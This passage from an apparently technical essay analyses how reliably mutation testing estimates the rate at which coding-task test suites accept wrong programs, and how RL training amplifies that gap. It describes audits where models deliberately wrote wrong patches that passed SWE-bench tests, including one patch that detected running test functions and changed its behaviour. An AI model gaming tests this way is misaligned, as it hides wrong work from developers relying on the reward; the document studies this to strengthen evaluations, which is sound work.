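A report of "no survivors" therefore means little without the number of mutants. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), which uses mutants to train models that write tests, reports the number of valid mutants and the share of duplicates for this reason. Suppose a suite kills 30 mutants, but 20 are copies of the other 10. If the mutants represent a wider population of errors, there are only 10 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 9.5% to 25.9%. The same problem affects audits that sample a model's programs. Zhang notes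 that finding no false acceptances among four passing programs is consistent with a rate as high as 60%.

### Many tasks with few mutants each

A training set may have thousands of tasks, so the developer may be able to run only 20 wrong mutants for each. If one of the 20 survives, the estimate is 5% with a Wilson interval of 0.9% to 23.6%, which is too wide to be very informative about that task.

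When many suites are compared, chance alone can make equally good ones look different. Suppose a developer tests the suites for 1,000 tasks with 20 mutants each, and every suite has a true false-acceptance rate of exactly 5%. By chance, about 358 suites will kill all 20 mutants and appear perfect, while about 75 will let through three or more and appear to accept at least 15% of wrong programs. A developer who repaired those 75 suites and measured them again with new mutants would see a large improvement even if the repairs had done nothing.

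The average rate over all the tasks, with 20,000 mutants in total, has a margin of error of only ±0.3 percentage points, but it doesn't show how the rate differs between test suites.

Shrinkage is a compromise between the separate estimates and the average. It moves each task's estimate towards the average rate μ, as if the tester had already seen M mutants that survived at that rate. If k of a task's n mutants survive, the estimate is

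(k + Mμ) ÷ (n + M)

The data can determine M. If all the suites were equally strict, the observed rates would vary only by chance, with a variance of μ(1 − μ) ÷ n. Any extra variance reflects real differences between tasks. Suppose each task has 20 mutants, the average rate is 5%, and the observed variance is 1.9 times what chance would produce. The design effect is then 1 + 19ρ = 1.9, so ρ is about 0.047. Under the usual model for these differences, M = (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ, or about 20.

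| Survivors out of 20 | Raw estimate | Wilson 95% interval | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 5.2% to 36.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 50% | 29.9% to 70.1% | 27.5% |

Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can badly understate the worst cases. In the last row, for example, the shrunken estimate is below the lower end of the task's own interval. Such tasks may be common enough to matter, since Zhang found no measurable leakiness on about two thirds of tasks and a great deal on some of the others. A developer can use the shrunken estimates to decide where to look first, and then run a few hundred more mutants on the tasks with the most survivors. The final estimate for those tasks should come from the new mutants alone, because the developer chose the tasks based on their results with the first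 20.

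## How well mutants predict which real wrong programs pass

A precise estimate from mutants is useful only if the tests treat mutants and real wrong programs alike. That could be true in three senses:

- ranking: suites that kill more mutants also catch more real errors;
- calibration: the share of mutants that survive equals the share of real wrong programs that pass;
- transfer: what holds for human programmers' errors also holds for language models' errors.

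Suppose 5% of mutants survive one test suite and 10% survive another, while the suites accept 20% and 30% of real wrong programs. The mutants rank the suites correctly, but their survival rates are far below the real acceptance rates. Most research has tested only the ranking, and only with human programmers' bugs. To estimate how often a suite accepts a code model's wrong programs, the survival rate must also be close to the acceptance rate, and this must hold for the model's bugs as well as human ones.

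### Real bugs with and without matching mutants

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs from the histories of five open-source Java programs. They separated each fix from unrelated changes, leaving two versions of the program that differed only by the bug. They then made mutants of the fixed version, changing only the classes the fix had modified.

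For each bug, the study ran the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes the bug. If the extra test killed mutants that the other tests had missed, the bug counted as coupled to those mutants. In that case, a tester who studied the surviving mutants might have written the missing test before anyone found the bug.

This was true of 262 bugs, or 73%. Part of the reason is that tests that run new code tend to kill many mutants there. The 222 bug-exposing tests that ran new statements killed an average of 28 additional mutants each. The other 258 averaged two, and 105 of them killed no additional mutants.

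Just and colleagues examined the 95 bugs without a matching mutant by hand.

| Reason | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing operators are too weak | 25 | Two arguments of the same type in the wrong order |
| A new operator could imitate the bug | 7 | A missing call that escapes special characters in text |
| No suitable operator | 63 | A wrong algorithm (37 of the 63) |

One bug in the last group was the condition `u * v == 0`, meant to check whether either number is zero. It gives the wrong answer when the product of two large numbers overflows to zero. The 63 bugs are 18% of the collection. A model that often chooses the wrong algorithm may have a larger share of errors that no mutant resembles.

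Requiring only one matching mutant per bug is a lenient standard. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) measured how strongly 32,002 mutants were coupled to 144 real bugs. It found that 51% of the bugs had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a bug. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* also found coupling between mutants and bugs that mattered in practice at Google.

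Just and colleagues tested whether mutation score ranks test suites by their ability to catch real bugs, using 35,141 automatically generated suites. For each of the 194 bugs that some suites caught and others missed, they compared the mutation scores of the two groups, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. The suites that caught the bug had significantly higher scores for 182 of the 194 bugs. Depending on the program, the average probability that a suite that caught the bug would outscore one that missed it was between 66% and 81%, where 50% would be chance.

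These experiments can't test calibration. Just and colleagues left equivalent mutants in their scores because they only compared the scores with each other.

### How much of the correlation comes from suite size

A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and catch more bugs, so mutation score and bug detection can rise together even if mutants add no information beyond the number of tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues tested this in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), using 231 bugs from the same Java collection and 68 bugs from four C programs. For each bug they drew 10,000 random suites of varying sizes from a large pool of tests, then 10,000 more at each of several fixed sizes.

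The correlation between mutation score and catching the bug was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when test suites varied in size, but fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when their size was fixed.

Part of this fall may be a statistical side effect. Suites of equal size tend to have similar mutation scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even if each extra point of score is worth as much as before. If the relationship is a straight line and the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to a fraction k of its former size, a correlation of r becomes

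kr ÷ √(1 − r² + k²r²)

When k is one quarter, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.14, so a low correlation at a fixed size doesn't prove that the score is useless. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the relationship between fault detection, test adequacy criteria, and test set size*, described substantial confusion among researchers about whether and how to control for size.

Papadakis and colleagues also found that, among suites of the same size, the 10% with the highest mutation scores caught the bug more often than randomly chosen suites. The average improvement was 11 percentage points for the Java bugs and 46 points for the C bugs, counting only the bugs where the improvement was statistically significant (138 of 231 Java bugs and 59 of 68 C bugs).

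They explain the weak correlations by the large number of irrelevant mutants. To measure how closely a mutant behaves like a bug, they used

similarity = tests that fail on both ÷ √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the bug)

Half of the bugs had a mutant with a similarity of at least 0.9, but only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5. If 10 mutants out of 1,000 behave like the bug, a suite that starts catching all 10 raises its mutation score by only one percentage point. Changes in how many of the other 990 it catches can easily hide that gain.

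If size explains most of the difference between two reward suites for the same task, a developer could choose between them by counting tests, which takes much less compute than running mutants. For this reason, *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), which compares suites with as few as 4 tests against suites with 81 or more, reports the number of mutants killed per test as well as the total. A developer who only needs to pick the better suite may not care whether it is better because of its size.

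The developer of a training set usually wants to find the tasks with the weakest tests, which requires comparing suites from different tasks. Just et al. and Papadakis et al. compared many suites for one program at a time, so their results don't show that mutation scores rank suites correctly across tasks. Scores for different tasks come from different reference solutions, and a solution full of arithmetic may produce mutants that are easier to detect than those from a solution full of conditions.

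### What an overstated score does to the estimate

Andrews (2005), an early study, supported using mutation scores to estimate how often tests detect real faults. It concluded that mutants made by mutation operators are similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. Just and colleagues summarise the study as finding no practically significant difference between mutation scores and detection rates for real faults. However, all the real faults came from one C program with about 5,900 lines. A later replication with the same program found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real-fault detection rates.

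If mutants are easier to catch than real errors, the mutation score overstates how well a suite works. Even a modest overstatement matters, because the false-acceptance rate is what remains after subtracting the share of wrong programs caught from 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that a suite kills a share m of wrong mutants, and that this is a fifth higher than the share of real wrong programs it catches. Then

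real false-acceptance rate = 1 − m ÷ 1.2

| Wrong mutants killed | Estimate from mutants | Real false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 20% | 33.3% |
| 94.6% (running example) | 5.4% | 21.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 16.7% |

A modest overstatement in the mutation score distorts the estimate more when the tests are better. For the weakest suite, the estimate is too low by a fifth, while in the running example the real acceptance rate is four times the estimate. A suite with a perfect mutation score would still accept one wrong program in six.

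Dividing every mutation score by 1.2 would not solve the problem, because the gap can differ greatly between suites, as the *SWE-Mutation* results showed.

Calibration also depends on which mutants the tester counts. For one set of tests in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, the mutation score was 26.09% with all mutants and 41.38% without those in code the tests never ran. An estimate of false acceptance has to include those mutants, because a suite accepts almost any error in code it doesn't run.

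### The laxity of model-written tests

SWT-Bench is a benchmark for tests that reproduce reported bugs. Each task has a buggy program, the project's fix and a reference test. A generated test normally counts as valid if it fails on the buggy program and passes on the fix. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) uses mutants to measure how well such a test also rejects wrong fixes.

For each task, the language model GPT-5-mini wrote 280 variants of the project's fix. Most were supposed to leave the bug in place but pass the tests, for example by silencing a warning or by handling only the input that the test used. The laxity rate of a generated test is

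laxity rate = variants that pass the generated test but fail the reference test ÷ all variants

The laxity rate differs from a false-acceptance rate because its denominator includes variants that the reference test accepts. Suppose 140 of the 280 variants pass both tests, 28 pass only the generated test, 14 pass only the reference test and 98 fail both. The laxity rate is 28 out of 280, or 10%, but the generated test accepts 28 of the 126 variants that the reference test rejects, or 22%. Some of the 140 variants that pass both tests are probably wrong too, since GPT-5-mini was meant to write wrong programs that pass tests.

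The researchers then checked whether laxity predicts how useful a test is. They gave each generated test to a repair agent and compared the agent's success rates on the same tasks with and without the test. Among the 1,104 valid tests, the median laxity rate was 20.2%.

| Generated tests | Number | Success without the test | Success with the test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, laxity below 20.2% | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 points |
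| Valid, laxity of 20.2% or more | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.0 points |
| Invalid (they reject the project's fix) | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 points |

The result doesn't depend much on the cutoff. The stricter tests stayed ahead by at least 5.6 points with cutoffs between 5% and 50%, although the median gave the largest gap of the cutoffs the paper lists. The stricter tests also helped more for each of the four systems that generated them.

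This is evidence for ranking with errors that a language model wrote, but it is less direct evidence about rewards, because the agent could read the test and use it as guidance, whereas a reward suite scores a program after the model has written it. The reference tests determined both the laxity rates and the success rates, so an error they miss doesn't affect either rate.

A second experiment in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* used an agent's ordinary mistakes. The agent wrote both a fix and a test for each of 433 tasks, and 166 of its fixes were wrong. In 80 of these cases, or 18.5% of all tasks, the agent's test was valid by the usual standard but also passed on the agent's wrong fix.

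The agent stopped when its fix passed its own test, so the final fixes exclude wrong attempts that the test rejected earlier. This means that neither 80 out of 433 nor 80 out of 166 is the false-acceptance rate of the tests.

The agent got both the fix and the test wrong on 86 tasks (19.9%), more than the 10.6% expected if the two kinds of mistake were independent. A model that misreads a bug report may build the same misunderstanding into its fix and its test. Mutants of a correct reference solution don't reflect that misunderstanding, so a generated test may kill most of them and still accept the model's own wrong fix.

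### Deliberate attacks on SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym

In Rajan's audit of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the attacker normally saw the first 30 lines of the project's fix, which it was not supposed to copy. The table shows the share of tasks with an accepted wrong patch, by attacker and by definition of a wrong patch. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Attacker | Any difference from the project's fix | Difference on an input that the bug report describes |
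|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The stricter definition in the last column excludes many harmless differences, but it may also exclude real errors on other inputs.

Some attacks that passed the tests were correct patches. When Sonnet 5.5 didn't see the fix, 31% of its passing patches matched it. For Sonnet 4, counting every passing patch as wrong would have raised the share of tasks where a wrong patch passed from 22.4% to 28.6%.

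Rajan also attacked R2E-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding agents. The attacker got patches accepted on four of the 16 usable tasks. On two of those four, the patches may have been correct, because the attacker's description of them matched the correct fix and the audit hadn't saved the full patches. The share of tasks that accepted a wrong patch is therefore between 2 and 4 out of 16, or 12.5% to 25%.

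The share of tasks with an accepted wrong patch can be far above the false-acceptance rate. If every wrong patch has the same probability F of passing and an attacker writes m independent wrong patches per task, the expected share of tasks with at least one success is

1 − (1 − F)ᵐ

If F is 5%, the share is 22.6% with five patches per task and 58.2% with seventeen. In Rajan's audit, both attackers could submit up to three patches per task, so the stronger one did better because of the patches it wrote. One successful patch checked whether particular test functions were running and changed its behaviour accordingly. A model trying to fix the bug would rarely write such a patch by accident.

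Rajan's results for another benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1, show how much attacks and ordinary attempts can differ. Attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Language-model reviewers confirmed only 12 (0.9%) of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the benchmark's public leaderboard as wrong. The 0.9% is a lower limit on the share of passing patches that were wrong, not a false-acceptance rate.

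### Why models solve the flagged tasks more often

If a task's tests accept wrong patches, other models should pass it more often than expected for its difficulty. Rajan checked this with public results from 134 submissions to SWE-bench. Sonnet 5.5 had broken 28 tasks in one run, and the submissions passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks with the same human difficulty rating.

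This gap is weaker evidence that weak tests inflate the results than it appears, because an attacker can only break a task by writing a patch that passes, and some tasks are hard to pass with any patch, right or wrong. Sonnet 5.5 passed 32 tasks in all, including the 28 it passed with a wrong patch. Flagging all 32 produced nearly the same gap, 27.1 points.

Rajan therefore compared the 28 broken tasks with random sets of tasks that the attacker could also pass, matched for difficulty. Random sets produced a gap at least as large 9% of the time. When Rajan pooled three runs and flagged the tasks broken in at least two of them, that share fell to 1.4%. Weak tests probably raise the pass rate, but most of the 28.6-point gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass.

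A correlation between mutation scores and pass rates wouldn't show that the tests accept wrong programs. Tasks with many surviving mutants might have high pass rates because their tests are lenient, or because short, simple problems tend to have few tests and are easier to solve. To distinguish the two, a study would have to check whether the passing programs are correct.

### Ordinary attempts on SWE-Gym

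In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, another set of tasks for training coding agents. They started with 2,265 tasks, removed or repaired those whose tests rejected correct fixes, and then measured false acceptance on 512 tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model made eight ordinary attempts at each task, and 1,854 different patches passed.

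A passing patch counted as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed a fault. The script had to give the same output on the original program and the project's fix, but a different output on the patch. This method finds patches that break working behavior, such as one that ignored an option of a function in the data library pandas. It misses patches that fix only part of the reported bug.

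By this rule, 484 of the passing patches (26.1%) were wrong, and another 37.3% remained undecided. The wrong patches came from 224 tasks, which is 51.9% of the 432 tasks with a passing patch and 43.8% of all 512. The 26.1% is the share of passing patches that were wrong, not the share of wrong patches that passed, so it isn't a false-acceptance rate. The task percentages aren't either, because they count a task once, however many of its wrong patches passed.

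The numbers do give a rough minimum for the false-acceptance rate. The model made 4,096 attempts, and since at least 1,854 passed, at most 2,242 failed. If every failed attempt was wrong, the tests accepted at least

484 ÷ (484 + 2,242) = 17.8%

of the wrong patches, pooled over all tasks. The true rate is higher if some failed attempts were correct or some undecided patches were wrong.

The minimum could instead be too high, mainly because some of the 484 may be correct. Two of the researchers checked 15 of them without seeing the verdicts, and one judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12. If only two thirds of the 484 are wrong, the minimum falls to 12.6%.

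The false-acceptance rate also appears to vary with how often the model passes a task. For each number of passes from one to eight, 19% to 36% of the passing patches were wrong. If all the suites were equally strict, Bayes' rule would make this share fall steeply as the model got more attempts right. Lenient tests may explain why it doesn't, because they also increase the number of passes. On a task where all eight attempts pass, the tests have accepted every wrong patch the model wrote.

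The audit also found that, of 2,001 tasks with fully judged tests, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. In one pandas task, the bug report called for a warning but didn't specify its wording, while the hidden test required the exact words of the project's own warning. Like the over-strict test of `position`, such a test can raise the mutation score by killing correct mutants.

### The missing direct comparison

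None of these studies compares the survival rate of mutants with the acceptance rate of a model's own wrong programs on the same tasks. PROBE's new tests rejected many of the agents' patches, but Li and colleagues didn't compare the two rates task by task.

Rajan came closest with 40 scientific tasks, whose graders check a program's results, such as fitted parameters, instead of its code. Rajan damaged the correct results in 780 ways, for instance by rescaling numbers or shuffling rows, and ran the graders on the damaged results. Five graders accepted a clearly wrong result. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted a table with missing answers.

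Sonnet 5.5 also attacked 67 tasks from the same benchmark and succeeded on one, which was not among those five. A more persistent attack failed on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five. Damaged results and attacks therefore exposed different weaknesses, but one successful attack is little evidence of how the two methods relate in general. Neither method used the mistakes a model makes while trying to solve the task.

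To compare mutants directly with real wrong programs, one would make mutants of each reference solution, collect a model's ordinary attempts at the same task, and label both without relying on the reward suite. The SWE-Gym tasks would be a good place to start because Zhang and colleagues have already examined the patches that passed. Someone would still have to check which of the failed patches are wrong.

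Such a study would need many attempts per task, because noisy rates can hide even a perfect relationship. The share of the variance in observed rates that reflects real differences between tasks is

nρ ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of programs per task and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same task. With ρ at 0.047, as in the earlier example with 1,000 tasks, this share is about 50% for 20 mutants and 20% for five wrong attempts. Even if the two true rates were identical on every task, the observed correlation would be only √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.32. With 100 mutants and 50 wrong attempts per task, it would be about 0.77.

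## Measuring a suite with the mutants used to improve it

Surviving mutants show a developer which tests are missing, but once the developer writes those tests, the same mutants can no longer measure the suite. In the running example, 20 of 372 wrong mutants survive. A developer who adds tests until all 20 die gets a mutation score of 100%, regardless of how many other wrong programs the new tests reject.

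Suppose the new tests reject a fraction g of the wrong programs that the old suite accepted. The false-acceptance rate then falls from F to

F × (1 − g)

For the 20 survivors, g is 1 because the developer kept writing tests until it was. For other wrong programs, g could be anywhere from 0 to 1. It was 0 for `max(xs[:2])` in the `largest` example. The 0.8% upper limit for a suite that kills all 372 mutants doesn't apply here, because the developer used those mutants to write the tests.

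### Holding some mutants back

The simplest remedy is to divide the mutants at random into a writing set and a measuring set, each with 186 mutants and 10 survivors. The developer looks only at the writing set and adds tests until they kill all its survivors. If these tests also kill 6 of the 10 survivors in the measuring set, g is about 60%, and the new false-acceptance rate is 4 out of 186, or 2.2%, with a Wilson interval of 0.8% to 5.4%.

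This is a fair estimate for the other mutants that the same operators can make from the same solution. It is probably too low for other kinds of error, because nearly every mutant in the measuring set closely resembles some in the writing set. A random split usually puts mutants of the same line in both sets, and given the clustering that *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* found, a test written for one of them will often kill the others.

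Mutant A subsumes mutant B if every test that kills A also kills B. If A is in the writing set and B is in the measuring set, a test written to kill A is certain to kill B too, so killing B adds no evidence. *Cerebro* (2021), a method for finding the mutants that subsume the rest, gives an example in which a suite kills 66.7% of all mutants but only 50% of the subsuming ones.

A stricter split holds back a whole family of operators. The developer writes tests for two of the three error classes, measures the suite on the third, and repeats this with each class held back in turn. The values in the last two columns below are invented for illustration.

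| Class held back | Survivors before | Survivors after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 12 of 120 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Arithmetic and constants | 3 of 180 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Returns and deleted statements | 5 of 72 | 3 | 4.2% |
| All | 20 of 372 | 14 | 3.8% |

Here g is only 30%. With the 60/10/30 weights for the model's own errors, the rate after adding the new tests is 5.9% instead of 3.8%. Each row uses a different set of new tests, so these figures describe how well this way of writing tests carries over to untargeted errors, not how a final suite with all the new tests would perform.

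Even a held-back family of mutants comes from a tool that edits one place in the reference solution. The developer can avoid this by splitting by generator, for example by writing tests using operator mutants and measuring them with a language model's mutants or, better, with real wrong programs.

If the developer examines the measuring set's four survivors and writes tests for them, that set also becomes part of the writing set and can no longer be used for measurement. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) addresses the general problem and proposes letting analysts consult held-back data only through an algorithm that protects against overfitting. In a crude version, a colleague would keep the mutants and report only the overall rate, though a developer who tried enough suites could still overfit to that rate.

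### Strengthening tests with mutants and measuring with real patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used mutants to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified and measured the result with patches from real coding agents. GPT-5 first wrote extra tests for each of the 500 tasks, including tests for relevant lines that its earlier tests hadn't run. It then wrote up to two mutants per task, following instructions to make each one a wrong patch that still passed the tests. In one task, a file reader had to recognise the word "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant recognised only "NO" and "no", and it passed because the tests didn't include any other form, such as "No".

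Three language-model judges voted on whether each mutant was equivalent to the project's fix. If a wrong mutant passed, GPT-5 wrote a test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant failed, GPT-5 loosened the tests responsible to keep them from being too strict.

The 30 leading agents had 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The procedure generated its tests without using these patches, so the selection effect doesn't inflate the figure, but over-strict tests might. The researchers found by hand that 53 tasks had tests tied to the project's own fix, and they repaired these tests before counting. Leaving those tasks out instead gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. The 53 tasks are 10.6% of the 500 tasks. Yu and colleagues call this a false-negative rate, but it doesn't measure the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

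The mutants account for a modest part of the result. GPT-5's initial tests alone lowered the agents' solve rates by an average of 10.3 percentage points. Adding tests for lines not yet run increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding tests based on the mutants increased it to 14.6. That is more than twice the drop from PROBE's tests on the same benchmark. Because the two studies used different agents, the comparison can't show whether the new tests caught more wrong patches or rejected more correct ones.

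### Mutation score as a reward

Developers also use mutation score as a reward when training models to write tests. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write tests one at a time, rewarding each test only for killing mutants that earlier tests had missed. The researchers generated the mutants with their own tool, which has six categories of operators.

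On HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems, the trained model's tests killed 74.0% of mutants, compared with 45.5% for CodeRM-8B, the model it started from. The mutants in this evaluation appear to come from the same tool as those used in the reward. The researchers also used the tests to choose among ten programs that another model wrote for each problem. The share of problems for which the tests chose a correct program rose by much less, from 45.7% to 48.8%.

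That is 80 problems instead of 75 with ten programs per problem, and 103 instead of 101 with twenty. Even if the two models' choices differed in correctness on only five problems in the ten-program test, all five would favour the same model by chance one time in 16.

The gains of 28.5 points in mutation score and 3 points in correct choices are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that the model learned little beyond catching mutants. A correct choice is possible only if at least one candidate program is correct, which was true of 70.1% of problems. A better test changes the choice only if it rejects a wrong program that would otherwise have been chosen. The tests also started from different code, with the reference solution used for measuring mutation score and the candidate programs, many of them wrong, used for choosing.

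Another comparison in the same experiment is more troubling for mutation scores. Tests from Qwen3-14B, a larger general-purpose model, killed more mutants than CodeRM-8B's (58.7% versus 45.5%) but led to fewer correct choices, 73 versus 75 with ten programs per problem and 91 versus 101 with twenty.

It is easier to judge whether training on mutants carries over when both results are rejection rates. In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write a whole suite at once. The basic reward was 80% mutation score and 20% the share of tests that passed on the reference solution. Suites earned a bonus if no other suite in the group matched or beat them on both quality and size. A standard tool, cosmic-ray, made the mutants for training and for four of the five evaluations. The fifth used wrong programs that people submitted to programming contests.

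| Evaluation | Wrong programs | Untrained model | MIST-RL method | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULT | Mutants | 14.5% | 31.3% | 49.9% |
| HumanEval+ | Mutants | 69.1% | 74.5% | 81.6% |
| MBPP+ | Mutants | 58.5% | 64.0% | 67.8% |
| TestGenEval-Lite | Mutants | 16.6% | 18.4% | 23.1% |
| CodeContests | Human submissions | 11.6% | 32.4% | 44.6% |

Ockhamareto's lead over the MIST-RL method is 12.2 points on human errors, within the range of 3.8 to 18.6 points on mutants. This is good evidence that the advantage isn't confined to mutants. The much larger gain over the untrained model is harder to interpret, because much of it may come from writing more valid tests. Only 13.8% of the untrained model's CodeContests tests passed on the reference solution, compared with 61.5% after training.

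Rewarding kills can also make tests less valid. When Huang and colleagues removed the part of the training signal that credits each test for its own kills, the mutation score on ULT fell from 49.9% to 41.2%, but the share of tests that passed on the reference solution rose from 68.8% to 77.1%.

### From familiar mutants to real wrong patches

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* compares several sources of wrong programs directly. A 30-billion-parameter model learned to write a bug fix and a test to check it. Most of the reward was for a correct fix. The test's reward rose with each known wrong program it rejected, with a bonus for rejecting them all and a deduction for rejecting a correct fix. The wrong programs were failed fixes from the model's other attempts and mutants of its own fix, made by fixed operators and by a different language model.

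The researchers then ran the model's tests on wrong programs with bugs that were not in the training set. The table gives the false-acceptance rates before and after this stage of training.

| Source of wrong programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operators used in training | 20% | 9% |
| Operators held back from training | 27% | 16% |
| A language model held back from training | 32% | 21% |
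| Wrong patches from other systems | 38% | 26% |

Training lowered every rate by 11 or 12 points, so the benefit carried over to real patches. But the rate for real patches fell by less than a third, while the rate for familiar operators fell by more than half. The tests accepted real wrong patches 1.9 times as often as familiar mutants before training and 2.9 times as often afterwards. A developer who used the ratio from before training to correct later mutation scores would therefore underestimate false acceptance.

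Even the rate for real patches depends on which generators wrote them. For the same trained model, the paper reports a rate of 12.6% on a bank of wrong patches from several generators. In both cases, a patch counts as wrong only if the benchmark's own tests reject it, which excludes the subtler errors that Yu and colleagues were looking for.

The paper also tests how much the mutants help the model fix bugs. Removing them from the reward lowered the share of bugs fixed at the first attempt from 43.0% to 38.1%, a difference of about 13 of 270 bugs. However, a model rewarded only for correct fixes reached 39.6%, so the version without mutants did worse than one with no reward for testing. The model trained with the full reward, of which mutants were only one part, scored 3.4 points higher than the model rewarded only for fixes.

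### Fresh mutants and changing adversaries

A developer can avoid the selection effect by making new mutants after the tests are final, because the tests can't have been written to catch them. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* does this for models trained against four sources of mutants.

| Mutants used in training | Training tasks with no survivors | Fresh mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed operators only | 100% | 66% |
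| Also a weak language model | 99% | 71% |
| Also a model related to the one in training | 95% | 78% |
| Also a strong language model | 88% | 85% |

The two columns rank the sources in opposite orders, so a developer who chose a source by the middle column would choose the worst one. With fixed operators alone, the model's tests left no surviving mutants on any training task but missed 34% of fresh mutants. Some of this gap may come from the change of tasks, because the fresh mutants belonged to bugs outside the training set.

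Other systems make new wrong programs throughout the process. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, an agent repeatedly improves a fix and its test, and a language model makes new mutants of the current fix in each round. The agent solved 8 percentage points more tasks with this loop than without it. *ATGen* (2025) trains a test-writing model against another model that looks for wrong programs the current test accepts. *Code-A1* (2026) trains two models against each other, rewarding one for writing code that passes and the other for writing tests that expose defects in that code.

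These methods prevent the tests from fitting one fixed list of mutants, but someone still chooses the source of the new programs. The mutants in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* follow four fixed instructions for writing wrong fixes. In *ATGen*, a program counts as wrong only if it fails a full reference suite, so training excludes errors that the suite misses. *Code-A1* uses a code model's own attempts, which are closer to the errors that matter for a reward. But the code model keeps changing, so rejecting 80% of its wrong programs late in training may be a better result than rejecting 90% early on. Comparing rounds requires a fixed set of programs that neither model trains on.

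Using a second generator is a partial check. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4.7 on 50 tasks, the new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 31 tasks, the same number as with GPT-5. The average solve rate fell by 15.9 points with GLM-4.7 and 19.4 with GPT-5. A stricter check would run each model's tests on the other's mutants. Even then, a low survival rate would not rule out errors that both models overlook.

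## From the estimate to the gap between test reward and true correctness

A false-acceptance rate measured before training describes the wrong programs the model writes at that point. Training makes every program that passes the suite more likely, correct or not, so the rate rises as the model learns. A calculation for a single task shows how far it can rise and how much of the reward goes to wrong programs.

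### Three kinds of program

Divide the programs that a policy might write for one task into three groups, and let each letter stand for the total probability of its group:

- c, correct programs;
- u, wrong programs that the suite accepts (undetected);
- d, wrong programs that the suite rejects (detected).

The three add up to 1. If the suite rejects no correct program, the average proxy reward is c + u, because both groups pass, while the average true reward is c. The gap between them is u, which equals (1 − c) × F.

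Suppose the model gets the task right 20% of the time and F is 8.25%, the estimate after reweighting the mutants to match the model's errors. Then u is 0.8 × 8.25%, or 6.6%, and d is 73.4%. The model passes the tests 26.6% of the time and is right 20% of the time, so the gap is 6.6 percentage points.

### What training does to the three groups

Many training methods keep the policy close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before training. They do this with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability ÷ reference probability) over the programs that the new policy writes. The method maximizes

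average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero for each program x, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives

ln(new probability of x ÷ reference probability of x) = reward of x ÷ β + a constant

Because the constant is the same for all programs and the reward is either 0 or 1, the probability of every passing program is multiplied by one number, and the probability of every failing program by a second, smaller number. Only the ratio of the two numbers, which we call k, matters.

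Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves the same result for GRPO with a KL penalty, leaving out a safeguard called clipping that limits the size of each update. In each round of training, the best policy multiplies all passing outputs by one factor relative to the reference policy. If p is the share of outputs that passed in the previous round, then, ignoring a small stabilizing constant,

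k = exp(1 ÷ (β × √(p(1 − p))))

When p is 26.6%, k in the first round is 9.6 with a β of 1 and more than six billion with a β of 0.1. Actual training takes a limited number of steps and doesn't reach the best policy in each round, so k is better understood as a measure of how far training has gone.

After training, the three groups are in the proportions k × c, k × u and d. Dividing by their sum gives the new probabilities:

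| k | Correct | Wrong and accepted (the gap) | Wrong and rejected | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 20.0% | 6.6% | 73.4% | 8.25% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 10.4% | 58.0% | 15.2% |
| 10 | 58.9% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 47.3% |
| 100 | 73.2% | 24.1% | 2.7% | 90.0% |
| Limit | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0% | 100% |

The share of passes that are wrong is u ÷ (c + u), or 24.8%, in every row, because the factor k multiplies both the top and the bottom and cancels. The gap is the pass rate times this share, so it approaches 24.8 percentage points as the pass rate approaches 100%.

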